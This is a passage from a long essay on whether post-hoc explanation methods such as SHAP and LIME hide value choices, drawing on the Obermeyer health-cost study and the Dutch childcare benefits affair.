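Counterfactual explanations depend on the idea of a "smallest" change. In the example, a clean payment record would have lowered the applicant's score to 0.3 and living elsewhere would have lowered it to 0.5, and the bank would have approved the loan in either case. Which change is smaller depends on how the distance measure weighs a missed payment against a move, and the data don't determine that. Someone also has to decide which changes are feasible. The applicant can't undo a missed payment but could move, though the bank doesn't know how difficult or expensive that would be. A designer who thinks nobody should have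 to move house to get a loan might mark the postcode as fixed. That is considerate, but it means the applicant never learns that the postcode was decisive.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree and what practitioners do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, all of whom used post-hoc methods daily. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said that explanations disagreed if they differed in the top inputs, their order or their signs. One had seen a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

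The team then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that used gradients, the measure of sensitivity behind saliency maps. One dataset, COMPAS, had seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models had to predict whether a commercial risk tool had rated a defendant as high risk. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank in both explanations. With photographs, the result depended on how finely the researchers divided the image. LIME and SHAP, which both worked with large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.001 for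 two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel.

In one study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS defendants. When SHAP was one of the two, they relied on it about two-thirds of the time. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal when a model does something a sensible person wouldn't expect.

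The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. Only 14 people answered, of whom seven had a personal rule, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The interviews and the computer experiments are better evidence. They show that the choice of method can change the reasons a person receives, and that in 2022 practitioners had no agreed way of choosing. They don't show that any of the methods is wrong, because a gradient and a SHAP value measure different things and should differ on a model like the bank's.

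More recent theory suggests that better settings alone won't solve the problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) examines what someone can rule out after reading an explanation. Many models could have produced the applicant's score, and the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the remaining models, as a group, are more limited in how they could treat a random sample of other people. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative in this sense if the model might be a decision tree of any depth, and informative if the reader knows that the tree has at most a certain depth. Gradients follow a similar pattern. So do counterfactuals, unless the change is the smallest possible, in which case everyone closer to the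 applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. Practical software searches for a nearby change but usually can't guarantee that it is the smallest. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help either.

Even the two-input model shows this on a small scale. The chart that gives the missed payment 0.5 and the postcode 0.3 compares the applicant with someone from elsewhere who has never missed a payment. The model $0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b$ produces the same chart, and it adds 0.3 to the score of everyone in the postcode. The model $0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6ab$ also produces it, but adds nothing for residents who have always paid and makes a missed payment count four times as much there as elsewhere. These are very different lending policies, and the applicant can't tell from the chart which one the bank uses.

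Günther and colleagues cover only tabular data, and their standard is strict because they count only what a reader can exclude with certainty. They think uninformative explanations can still give helpful hints to someone debugging a model. They propose giving people additional information, such as how complex the model is. Their work shows that a chart may depend on the recipient assuming, without being told to, that the model is fairly simple, but this is not evidence of a hidden value choice.

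### Whose idea of an explanation

Leif Hancox-Li, then at the bank Capital One, and Elizabeth Kumar, then at the University of Utah, point out in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) that making the bars add up neatly is also a choice. They draw on feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how people's social position affects what they know and rejects the ideal of a "view from nowhere". They accept that attribution methods contain values, but object that the people who invent and use the methods often don't acknowledge those values.

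They first criticise the claim to universality, because papers on new methods call certain properties desirable without adding for whom or for what purpose. Lundberg and Lee's appeal to the Shapley value is one example, although game theorists had described some of its axioms as "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent". The requirement that shares add up to the whole gap works well for models that simply add up their inputs. In the postcode model, however, 0.2 of the score arises only when both facts are present and belongs to neither alone, but the Shapley rule gives half to each. Equal division is reasonable for two players who need each other to win, but less obviously so for a missed payment and an address.

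Researchers have long disputed whether an explanation should follow the model or the data. In a simple example from Merrick and Taly, a removal company's model recommends applicants if they are men and ignores everything else. In the company's data, all the good lifters happen to be men. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee first defined it, fills in missing values from people who resemble the applicant, so knowing that someone lifts well also reveals that he is a man. For a man who lifts well, lifting and sex then get equal credit, which conceals how far the model relies on sex. KernelSHAP, a common version that ignores the link between the two inputs, gives all the credit to sex.

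Merrick and Taly prefer methods that ignore such links, and Sundararajan and Najmi warn that with other methods an auditor could accuse a model of using something that isn't one of its inputs. But if the model's only input were the lifting score, a method that follows the data would still give sex a small share, and someone looking for indirect discrimination might want that. Hancox-Li and Kumar also object that defenders of the methods that ignore these links tested them on loan data by changing one fact about an applicant at a time, though people often can't change just one.

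Finally, Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that programmers like tools that anyone can plug in without knowing how they work. They cite a study of data scientists, many of whom trusted SHAP charts that they couldn't describe correctly. A person running such a tool may not know that its default baseline is a decision someone made.

Hancox-Li and Kumar ran no experiments, and much of their mathematical criticism doesn't depend on feminist philosophy. Sundararajan and Najmi, who work at Google, had already made some of the same points from the axioms alone. Hancox-Li and Kumar use the philosophy to answer who should choose. They want the people these systems affect, especially those with little power, to help design the explanations, and they want software to display several accounts of a decision side by side. They want to keep formal methods, because nobody can explain an algorithm without them.

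Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, look instead at what the inventors of each method took an explanation to be. They use the original papers to work out whether the inventors thought explanations exist independently of the people who want them (ontology) and how far they thought anyone can know them (epistemology). They then sort the methods into four groups. They class a plain gradient as logical positivist, meaning that the explanation is in the model and calculation reveals all of it. They class LIME and SHAP as contemporary realist, meaning that an explanation exists but people can study it only from a particular standpoint. Interpretive methods aim at something that makes sense to a human observer. Postmodern methods, such as Integrated Gradients, describe only the difference between a case and a reference case.

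Small technical changes can move a method from one group to another. Integrated Gradients, for instance, adds up ordinary gradients along a path from the reference case to the case in question. A hospital that compares a heat map of ordinary gradients with one from Integrated Gradients may therefore be comparing two ideas of what an explanation is.

The classification of SHAP is doubtful, however. Mattioli and colleagues separate it from the postmodern methods because its reference comes from the training data, which makes it "structurally fixed and not subjective". The postcode example suggests otherwise, because someone at the bank decides whose records go into the data, and someone can run SHAP against accepted applicants only, as Merrick and Taly did. Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their groups aren't always clear. Their analysis also supports the first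 premise only indirectly, because an assumption about what explanations are becomes a moral choice only when it affects what a patient or an applicant can object to.

### Declaring the choice

Defenders of these methods can accept everything so far and still reject the charge. Merrick and Taly, who worked for Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation software, concluded that the baseline should be "consciously chosen by the explainee", the person who receives the explanation, rather than treated as a technical detail. A student who gets a B+ from grading software should be able to ask for a comparison with work that got an A-, the next grade up, instead of with everyone's work.

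Some people also argue about baselines on moral grounds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers the notices that lenders send to refused applicants. One purpose of such a notice is to teach people where their application fell short, which is a reason to compare them with someone who was approved. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't determine which approved person to use. In the postcode example, the bank would approve all three people in the table, so the postcode's share could still be 0.3, 0 or 0.4. The paper's treatment of the Shapley weights has a similar limit, since it identifies a moral consideration that any division of the gap has to take into account but offers no rule to replace the existing one.

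The better reply is that mathematics makes the value choice visible. Anyone with access to the model can change the baseline and calculate again. A reader can see from the three rows of the table together, but not from any single row, that the postcode matters and that it matters more for people who have missed a payment. A loan officer who tells the applicant "you missed a payment" has also assumed a comparison, probably with a neighbour who didn't, but nobody can rerun the officer's reasoning with a different comparison. Without the formulas, the value choice would still be there but would be harder to find.

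The arithmetic settles about half of the premise, because it proves that post-hoc methods contain value choices. The other half, that they present their results as neutral measurement, is true of charts that don't name their baseline and of papers that offer one set of axioms as right for every purpose. It isn't true of the mathematics, as researchers in the field have said in print since at least 2019. A bank could fix its chart now by printing the baseline next to the bars and running another comparison on request. Applicants usually can't run one alone, because the bank has the model and can pick whichever baseline suits it. Even a disclosed baseline wouldn't tell an applicant why a postcode should count at all.

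## What the calculation leaves out and when that matters morally

The bank's postcode model has no input for why an applicant missed a payment or for what a refusal will do to them. Critics of XAI call this externalisation, but they use the word for several things that don't always occur together.

### Three senses of externalisation

In the simplest sense, the calculation leaves something out when the function that turns an applicant's data into a score doesn't include it. Suppose the applicant missed the payment because an employer paid wages late. If no input records the late wages, no attribution can assign them a share of the score.

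A matter can also fall outside the designers' responsibility. A company that sells credit models can answer a complaint by saying that it only supplies scores and the bank decides. The bank can answer that the score came from the supplier. Nobody then has to do anything about the matter, even if everyone can see it in the data.

The word can also mean a cost that someone leaves to others, as when a factory saves money by letting its waste run into a river. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank doesn't pay for that mistake and will probably never learn of it, because it can't observe whether someone would have repaid a loan they never got.

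Every function has a limited number of inputs, so it is easy to prove that something is missing from one, but that proves very little about who is responsible or who is harmed. A blood test result, for example, doesn't show whether the patient wants treatment, and the laboratory isn't responsible for finding out. This does no harm, because the doctor asks. A bank, on the other hand, could put every known fact about a district into its model, accept full responsibility for the results and still charge the residents more than it should.

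### The question that XAI algorithms answer

In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) describe what is missing from the formal object more carefully than most critics do. They think XAI is now treated as a cure for almost every worry about machine learning, and they find the same reasoning in many papers: a model lacks some capability, such as interpretability; an XAI algorithm supplies it; and the capability then brings about a goal, such as trust. The last step usually has no argument behind it. People can understand a model and still distrust it, and a good track record can lead them to trust a system they don't understand.

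To find out what the algorithms can do, Renftle and colleagues imagine Alice, an email user whose spam filter has just caught a message. She might ask seven things:

- why the filter classified this message as spam
- how the filter tells spam from other email
- what distinguishes the emails with the two labels
- how the filter works
- whether it works like the filter she used before
- why it disagrees with her about this message
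- what distinguishes spam from normal email in the world at large.

Renftle and colleagues then eliminate the questions that XAI algorithms don't address. People have to settle what actually counts as spam, and if email users disagree, no model can supply the definition. A full answer to why the filter caught this message, or to how it works, would have to cover how its makers collected the data and chose among possible models, but an attribution method can run without that information. Questions that compare the filter with the old one or with Alice's own opinion have trivial answers, because two complex systems almost never work the same way. XAI addresses the question of what distinguishes the labelled emails only as a by-product.

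The remaining question is how the filter tells spam from other email. More generally, the question is how to represent a model as a simple function of interpreted attributes, which are attributes people can name and discuss, such as the sender's domain or the word "money". Technical attributes, by contrast, are numbers used only for computation, such as one entry in the long list that represents an email inside the filter. Answering the question therefore takes both approximation and translation. Approximation replaces a complicated function with a simpler but less faithful one. Translation connects technical attributes with words people use, which can be trivial, difficult or, where no word exists, impossible.

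So XAI can help show the refused applicant how the model turns payments and postcodes into a score. It can answer almost none of the other questions the applicant might have, which supports the premise. But the elimination depends on a demanding reading of "why". Renftle and colleagues themselves mention that one way to explain why the filter caught the message is to give a counterfactual, such as a few changed words that would have let it through. Most people would call that at least part of an answer.

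The analysis also understates what is missing. Alice is curious, but nobody has wronged her. She doesn't ask who decided to filter her email or how she can get a message back. Her disagreement with the filter is trivial to explain if the only question is how two systems differ, but when a bank's model classifies an applicant as a bad risk and the applicant disagrees, that disagreement is the whole dispute. Renftle and colleagues leave goals of this kind for later work. They advise only that researchers describe the technical question they can answer and stop attaching words like "trust" and "fairness" to it without explaining the connection.

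### Five traps, applied to explanation

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that researchers on fair machine learning have taken too far computer science's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. In their view, fairness is a property of a whole social or legal system, such as employment or criminal justice. A model is only one component, so calling the model fair is a category error. They describe five traps that this error leads to. Although they wrote about fairness research, each trap has a counterpart in XAI.

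The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system to which a social standard applies. The main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The software outputs a risk score, but what matters to the defendant is whether the judge orders release, bail or detention. Judges follow some recommendations and ignore others, so a guarantee about the scores may not hold for the detentions. Similarly, an explanation of the score can be completely faithful and still leave out why the defendant is in jail, because the judge may have had other reasons.

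Programmers value code that works anywhere, and this leads to the portability trap, in which a tool made for one social setting misleads people in another. Selbst and colleagues cite Madeleine Akrich's research on generators and light bulbs that French engineers designed for West Africa, which failed there because the engineers hadn't considered how villages would share generators or pay for power. LIME and SHAP seem especially prone to this trap, since much of their appeal is that people can apply them to any model. An engineer who sees a suspicious bar on a chart can inspect the model, test it and change it, but someone who receives the same chart in a refusal letter can't.

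The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a concept like fairness. American employment law shows how much a definition can miss. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. If a hiring test screens out one group disproportionately, a court can also ask whether the test relates to the job and whether the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. An attribution can provide evidence about the reasons for a decision, but it doesn't help a court assess the alternative because it describes only the existing model.

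The ripple effect trap concerns what happens after a technology arrives. A judge who sees risk scores every day may come to care more about dangerousness than about rehabilitation because dangerousness has a number. Explanations could have a similar effect. A caseworker who sees five bars on a chart might look into those five factors and stop asking about anything else. Selbst and colleagues want researchers to investigate such effects where the technology is used, and the suggested effect of explanations needs the same investigation before anyone relies on it.

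The remaining trap, solutionism, is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. XAI alone can't avoid this trap, because it has nothing to explain until someone has built a model.

The comparison between fairness research and XAI is imperfect, because calling a model fair makes a claim about society, while "the postcode contributed 0.3" only describes a model and can be true whatever the bank then does. The traps matter for XAI when someone uses such a description to defend a refusal or a detention.

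Selbst and colleagues also accept abstraction, which they call essential to computer science, and agree that a model of every person and institution involved would be useless. They ask designers to include at least one social element alongside the technical ones, and to be clear about where they draw the model's boundary. They also see a use for explanation. They suggest that a court might make risk scores contestable by combining interpretable models with a formal procedure in which a defence lawyer can challenge the result before the judge.

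### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, which did not take race as an input. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and included the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. The software automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

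Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side of the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

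The fault was in the target, the quantity a model is trained to predict. The developers wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the software to predict medical costs. It did that well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on poverty, transport, discrimination and distrust of doctors, all of which can prevent sick people from getting care. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, accurate predictions of cost understate Black patients' needs.

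A made-up model shows why a faithful attribution might not reveal this. Suppose it predicts next year's cost as $1,000 for each chronic condition plus half of last year's spending. One patient has four conditions and spent $6,000 last year. Another has five conditions but spent only $4,000, because the nearest clinic was two bus rides away. The model predicts $7,000 for both. Suppose the baseline is a patient with three conditions and $3,000 of spending, for whom the model predicts $4,500. The attributions are then as follows.

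| Patient | Share of conditions | Share of past spending | Total above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four conditions, spent $6,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Five conditions, spent $4,000 | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |

Every number in the chart is correct, and it shows that the sicker patient's illness counted for more. But it doesn't show that spending on this patient was low because they couldn't get care, or that the hospital should have been predicting something else.

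A careful reader who knows that the programme is for sick people might still wonder why the chart has a bar for past spending. This clue would be much stronger if the chart called the output "predicted cost" instead of "risk score", which would take no new mathematics. Even then it would only be a clue, because the chart doesn't show whether people with equal scores are equally sick.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same hospital's data, each with a different target, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

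| Target | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ only moderately on the usual performance measures, and their makers could have defended any of them as reasonable. But the choice of target nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top-ranked group. An attribution for a single patient describes only one of the three models.

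The most important moral choice was therefore outside the function, which is consistent with the premise. But Obermeyer and colleagues found, measured and largely repaired the problem by calculation, which fits the critics' charge less well. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers could find and repair the problem because they had information that attribution methods don't use, namely the patients' later health and the developers' choice of target.

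Some formal methods can represent what the calculation leaves out. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe one, causal modelling, in a 2020 article for Nature, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. A causal model is a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. In the hospital's case, a researcher could add access to health care as an unmeasured factor, draw an arrow from it to cost, and calculate how much the conclusions would change if access differed between ethnic groups. The model would then include an account of where last year's spending came from, which an attribution method takes as given.

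But people have to supply the account. Kusner and Loftus stress that many diagrams can fit the same data, so researchers need experiments, social scientists and the people affected to help choose between them. They also think some problems call for no algorithm at all. If ethnic origin influences nearly every fact in the diagram, they write, an algorithm would only cover up a system that needs fundamental change. The omission of access to care is therefore a limit of post-hoc methods that other formal methods can partly overcome, although mathematics can't determine which omitted matters belong in the diagram.

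### A citizenship field and a €3,000 threshold

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs the system behind the Dutch childcare benefits affair from official sources, mainly a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the December 2020 report of a parliamentary committee. From 2013 the tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model was partly self-learning, and one of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", so people without Dutch citizenship got higher risk scores. The tax authority suspended the payments of parents with high scores, and an official then reviewed their files without being able to see which information had produced the score.

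A feature attribution could have revealed the role of citizenship. An official reviewing a foreign parent's file would have seen a bar for citizenship, provided the baseline included Dutch citizens. That bar could have been important evidence of discrimination for an official or a court.

Someone at the tax authority already knew that the model used citizenship, because someone there had put the field into it. A published list of inputs would also have exposed this, without any XAI. The attribution would have added how much citizenship counted in a particular case. It would have been more useful if the authority had removed the field and the model had picked up the same pattern from something like postcodes, although the reader would then have had to know who lives where.

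Most of the other failures happened outside the model. The state paid childcare benefits in advance, and they covered up to 96% of low-income families' childcare costs. If a parent forgot a signature on the childcare contract or paid their own small contribution late, the tax authority could demand the whole amount back. Poorer families had received more, so they often owed more. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. When parents asked which document was missing or which entry was wrong, officials often didn't answer.

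One of the harshest rules was also one of the simplest. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and demanded back more than €3,000, it automatically assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Anyone can understand this rule, and by the standards of XAI it is an interpretable model with a single threshold. The authority used it to get through thousands of requests faster, but it harmed people who had often made only a small mistake. Some families lost their homes because they couldn't pay.

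Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. The severe enforcement policy dates from 2011, two years before the model. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, a warning that didn't require knowing how a risk score works. Stamboliev's suspicion that XAI would have changed little for the accused parents is therefore well supported where the harm came from the repayment rules and official silence. It is weaker where the harm came from the selection of parents, because examining the model's inputs might have stopped the use of citizenship years sooner.

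An auditor who only checked whether the inputs included a protected characteristic would have caught the Dutch model but cleared the American software, which excluded race. An attribution is a more precise version of the same check. It works when the wrong lies in using a particular input, but it can miss a wrong that lies in predicting the wrong thing or in what officials do with the prediction.

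### Every model leaves things out

Defenders of XAI can accept both cases and reply that models are meant to leave things out. Economists calculate with perfectly rational people, and physicists calculate with frictionless planes without being accused of reducing the world to smooth surfaces.

Will Fleisher applies this reasoning to post-hoc methods, as Knoks and Raleigh summarise in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*. He holds that people understand why something happened if they grasp, and can use, information about the causal patterns behind it. LIME's simple formula doesn't match the network exactly, but if it captures some of these patterns, a person can use it to predict what a change in the inputs would do. Similarly, an engineer can use Newton's physics for a bridge even though relativity is more accurate. Fleisher concludes that imperfect faithfulness is no reason in principle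 to reject an explanation.

Other philosophers are less confident. Juan Durán compares post-hoc explanations to Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which could account for the apparent backward motion of the planets without giving any real knowledge of why it occurs. Babic and colleagues warn of "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a system works. Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher that simplification is acceptable in principle, but they point out that a physicist who ignores friction knows it is missing and can estimate its effect. Nobody has such independent knowledge of how a deep network gets from input to output, so nobody can be sure what LIME has left out or when it will matter.

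This is a good defence against the complaint that explanations are unfaithful, but it doesn't address the premise. Fleisher is concerned with the parts of a network that an explanation omits, whereas the critics object that the network itself omits parts of the world. The second kind of omission is sometimes easier to discover. Nobody may know which of a network's internal patterns LIME has missed, but the manufacturer of the health software knew that it predicted cost, and the Dutch authority knew its own repayment rules. Finding these omissions required questioning people and examining documents and outcomes.

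Uwe Peters and Inkeri Koskinen have debated each other on whether XAI can bridge the gap in science, where researchers use opaque AI to classify large amounts of data. Koskinen thinks scientists can rationally trust each other's results only if someone can explain and take responsibility for the choices behind each classification, including choices that involve values. In Koskinen's view, XAI doesn't give researchers a way, even in theory, to check whether classifications are morally and socially acceptable.

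Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), replies that it does. Developers can use LIME or SHAP to see whether a sensitive feature such as gender or race unduly affected a classification. They can then test whether the explanation is right by hiding the highlighted features to see whether the model gets worse, comparing several explanation methods, adding noise to the data, or changing one feature at a time and watching the output. Peters concedes that no method is foolproof and that current ones still have a long way to go, but thinks that several checks together can provide strong support.

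Peters also argues that Koskinen demands more of machines than of people. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, describe years of training and cite a record of accurate diagnoses. Colleagues accept this, although nobody can observe all the mental processes behind the diagnosis. If that counts as a justification, Peters sees no reason why a highlighted image and details of the model's training and accuracy couldn't as well.

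Peters is right that Koskinen's claim is too strong. The Dutch model is a counterexample, because an attribution could have given an official good evidence that a classification was unacceptable. But the American software shows that a classification can be unacceptable even without such evidence. Race wasn't an input, and the explanation could have passed all of Peters's checks. Hiding past spending, for instance, would have made the predictions of cost worse, which would have confirmed that the explanation was faithful. These checks test whether an explanation matches the model, not whether the model's target is the right one, so LIME and SHAP can help to show that a model is wrong in some ways but can't show that it is morally acceptable.

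Even where LIME and SHAP help, a person still has to judge whether the influence was undue. The neuroradiologist's training and record are also facts from outside the scan. So Peters's best example of a justification consists mostly of things that LIME and SHAP don't calculate, and the people responsible for a model would have to add them.

### When an omission becomes a reduction

The cases suggest a way to tell harmless abstraction from reduction. An omission is harmless if what is missing would not affect the moral question people are using the explanation to answer, or if someone else has the information, authority and duty to deal with it. It is reduction if what is missing would affect that question, nobody else is in a position to deal with it, and an institution or researcher still presents the explanation as the answer.

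An engineer debugging a classifier does not reduce ethics to mathematics, because no moral question depends on the explanation. The blood test leaves out the patient's wishes, which matter a great deal, but the doctor asks about them. A bank that answers "why should my postcode count against me?" by sending its chart does reduce a moral question to mathematics, unless someone at the bank can also defend the use of postcodes and change the decision if the defence fails.

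People who are meant to correct for an omission need real information and authority. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made the final decision about many of the patients and could see things the software left out. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the figure to 26.9%. The doctors had corrected only a small part of the bias, so having a human in the process didn't make the omission harmless.

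The criterion also depends on who asks the question. An institution could easily meet it by narrowing the question until its explanation fits, for example by deciding that applicants only want to know which inputs lowered their score. Selbst and colleagues describe a similar move in the history of technology, where people redefine a problem to fit a solution they already have. The criterion must therefore use the question that the affected person can reasonably ask, which in the Dutch case was often just which document was missing.

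No formula can apply this criterion. People will disagree about whether an omission matters morally, and someone who objects to scoring people at all will find a serious omission in every model. But the criterion does separate the charge that an institution neglected something important from the charge that XAI reduced ethics to mathematics. Critics often make the two together, though an institution can be guilty of neglect with or without XAI. The hospital and Dutch cases both involve serious neglect, but neither shows XAI reducing ethics to mathematics, because Obermeyer and colleagues describe no attribution tool at the hospital and Dutch officials received risk scores without reasons.

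## Whether the field treats ethical problems as technical ones

Critics start from the premise that researchers and policymakers see opacity as the ethical problem and expect computing to remove it. A single paper that leaves politics out is weak evidence that they believe this. Better evidence comes from documents in which sponsors and governments state what they wanted, counts across many papers, and researchers who have worked in the field and know what it rewards.

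### Two official ideas of an explanation

In *Please Explain*, Hafermalz and Huysman (2021) compared the 2019 ethics guidelines by the European Commission's expert group with DARPA's published material about its XAI programme. Both call for explainable AI.

The expert group's definition of explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as where to use the system. The group wanted people whose lives a system significantly affects to be able to demand an explanation suited to their expertise. It also wanted organisations to be able to explain how far the system shapes their decisions, why the designers built it as they did, and why the organisation uses it at all.

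DARPA's documents describe a user with a task. One diagram shows a single unnamed man scratching his head over a system's output, and lists what a better system would let him think, such as "I know when to trust you". Hafermalz and Huysman try to apply this description to a refused loan, but they can't tell whether the user is the bank or the customer, or whether the task is to apply for the loan or to assess the application. They knew of no technical project working on explanations of how a system influences an organisation, and they suspect that the two communities are talking past each other.

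On paper, European policymakers treated the problem as more than opacity. DARPA's narrower view came first, since its programme dates from 2016 and the European guidelines from 2019. But this comparison covers only two sets of documents, and Hafermalz and Huysman call it an initial analysis by outsiders. DARPA also never undertook to serve loan applicants. And it seems reasonable for computer scientists to leave the question "why do you use this system?" to the managers who decided to use it, as long as somebody asks the managers.

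Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, give reasons to doubt that anybody will. They studied the wording of the same guidelines using the concept of an "empty signifier", from the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe. An empty signifier is a word that allies keep vague so that each can read their own aims into it. For example, people who want greener growth and people who want less growth can both campaign for "sustainability". Lawyers, ethicists and companies can likewise all support "Trustworthy AI" while wanting different things from it. Stamboliev and Christiaens don't regard this vagueness as a failure, because it holds a coalition together. But they think one partner always leads such a coalition, and they argue that industry leads this one.

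Their first piece of evidence is that, in the guidelines, companies innovate and ethicists deal with the consequences afterwards. The guidelines also treat trustworthiness partly as a way for European firms to gain an advantage over American and Chinese ones. The expert group discusses conflicts between ethical principles, but hardly any between ethics and profit. Amazon's hiring software, which turned out to be biased against women, is an example of a conflict with profit, since fairness was at odds with the wish to screen CVs cheaply. Finally, the checklist for assessing a system is voluntary, and only a manager could answer it, because it addresses a "you" who owns data sets and assigns tasks to staff.

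This supports the charge of depoliticisation better than the charge of reducing ethics to mathematics. The checklist consists of questions in ordinary language, and Stamboliev and Christiaens don't analyse what the expert group wrote about explanation. The group's passage on explanation complicates their view that the guidelines rule out asking whether to pursue an AI project at all, because a company that has to give its reasons for using a system has to address that question. But if the assessment is voluntary and in-house, the company decides both what to ask and whether its answer is good enough. Stamboliev and Christiaens acknowledge that they read only one document closely, that the group had no mandate to write binding rules, and that ethicists and industry are not really two separate camps.

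### Problems without agreed facts or standards

Planners call a problem "wicked" when people disagree about both the facts that define it and the standards for solving it. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, takes up an argument by de Bruijn and colleagues (2022) that governments face many such problems. Governments hope that XAI will calm worries about opaque automated decisions, but a decision is hard to explain when the matter decided is itself unclear, and harder still for people who see explanation as purely technical.

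In the Dutch benefits affair, for example, officials and parents could disagree about how much fraud there was, whether a forgotten signature counted as fraud, and how many false accusations were too many. A chart explaining a parent's risk score would have presupposed answers to all three questions.

So a correct explanation may not settle a disagreement about standards, but the people who disagree still need to know what the system did. Wicked problems aren't unique to computing, and a minister who explained the policy in a speech would have left the same disagreements in place.

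The argument is weaker as evidence about what researchers believe. The Communications of the ACM article asserts that many current approaches view explainability as purely technical, and mostly supports this with examples of explanations that failed the people who received them. In one example, a heat map meant to show why a system had diagnosed pneumonia covered a large part of one section of a lung, without indicating what in that area had mattered. The article recommends that computer scientists work with lawyers, ethicists, psychologists, sociologists and designers. That would probably produce better heat maps, but it's less clear that it would help where people's interests conflict, which is what makes many of these problems wicked.

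### Four cases from inside the field

Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) give more direct evidence in *Making Power Explicable in AI*. They describe four points at which XAI research, including some of their own, departed from its ethical purpose. Two of the three develop explanation methods for medical images.

Jin and colleagues first argue that if explainability is an ethical principle because it lets people oversee AI, explanations should mainly serve people without technical training. Engineers oversee systems too, but they often belong to the organisation that needs overseeing. Jin and colleagues cite Bhatt and colleagues (2020), who found that most explanation tools in actual use instead helped machine-learning engineers debug their own models. They also cite Okolo and Lin (2024), who studied 12 practitioners on "AI for social good" projects in the Global South. Many of those who used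 XAI said their main reason was to help get their papers published.

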